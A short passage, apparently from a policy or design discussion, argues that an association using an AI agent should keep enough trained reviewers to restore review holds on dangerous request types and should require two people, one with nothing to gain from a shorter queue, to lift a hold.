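Restoring a hold also requires reviewers. If the association moved its reviewers to other jobs when it relaxed the rules, a bad update could leave someone who has time for 20 requests a day with 80. The association should keep enough trained staff to hold its most dangerous types of request at short notice, and let the agent stop work on the others until the queue clears. The software should be able to restore a hold automatically, but two people should have to agree to lift one, and at least one of them should gain nothing from a shorter queue.
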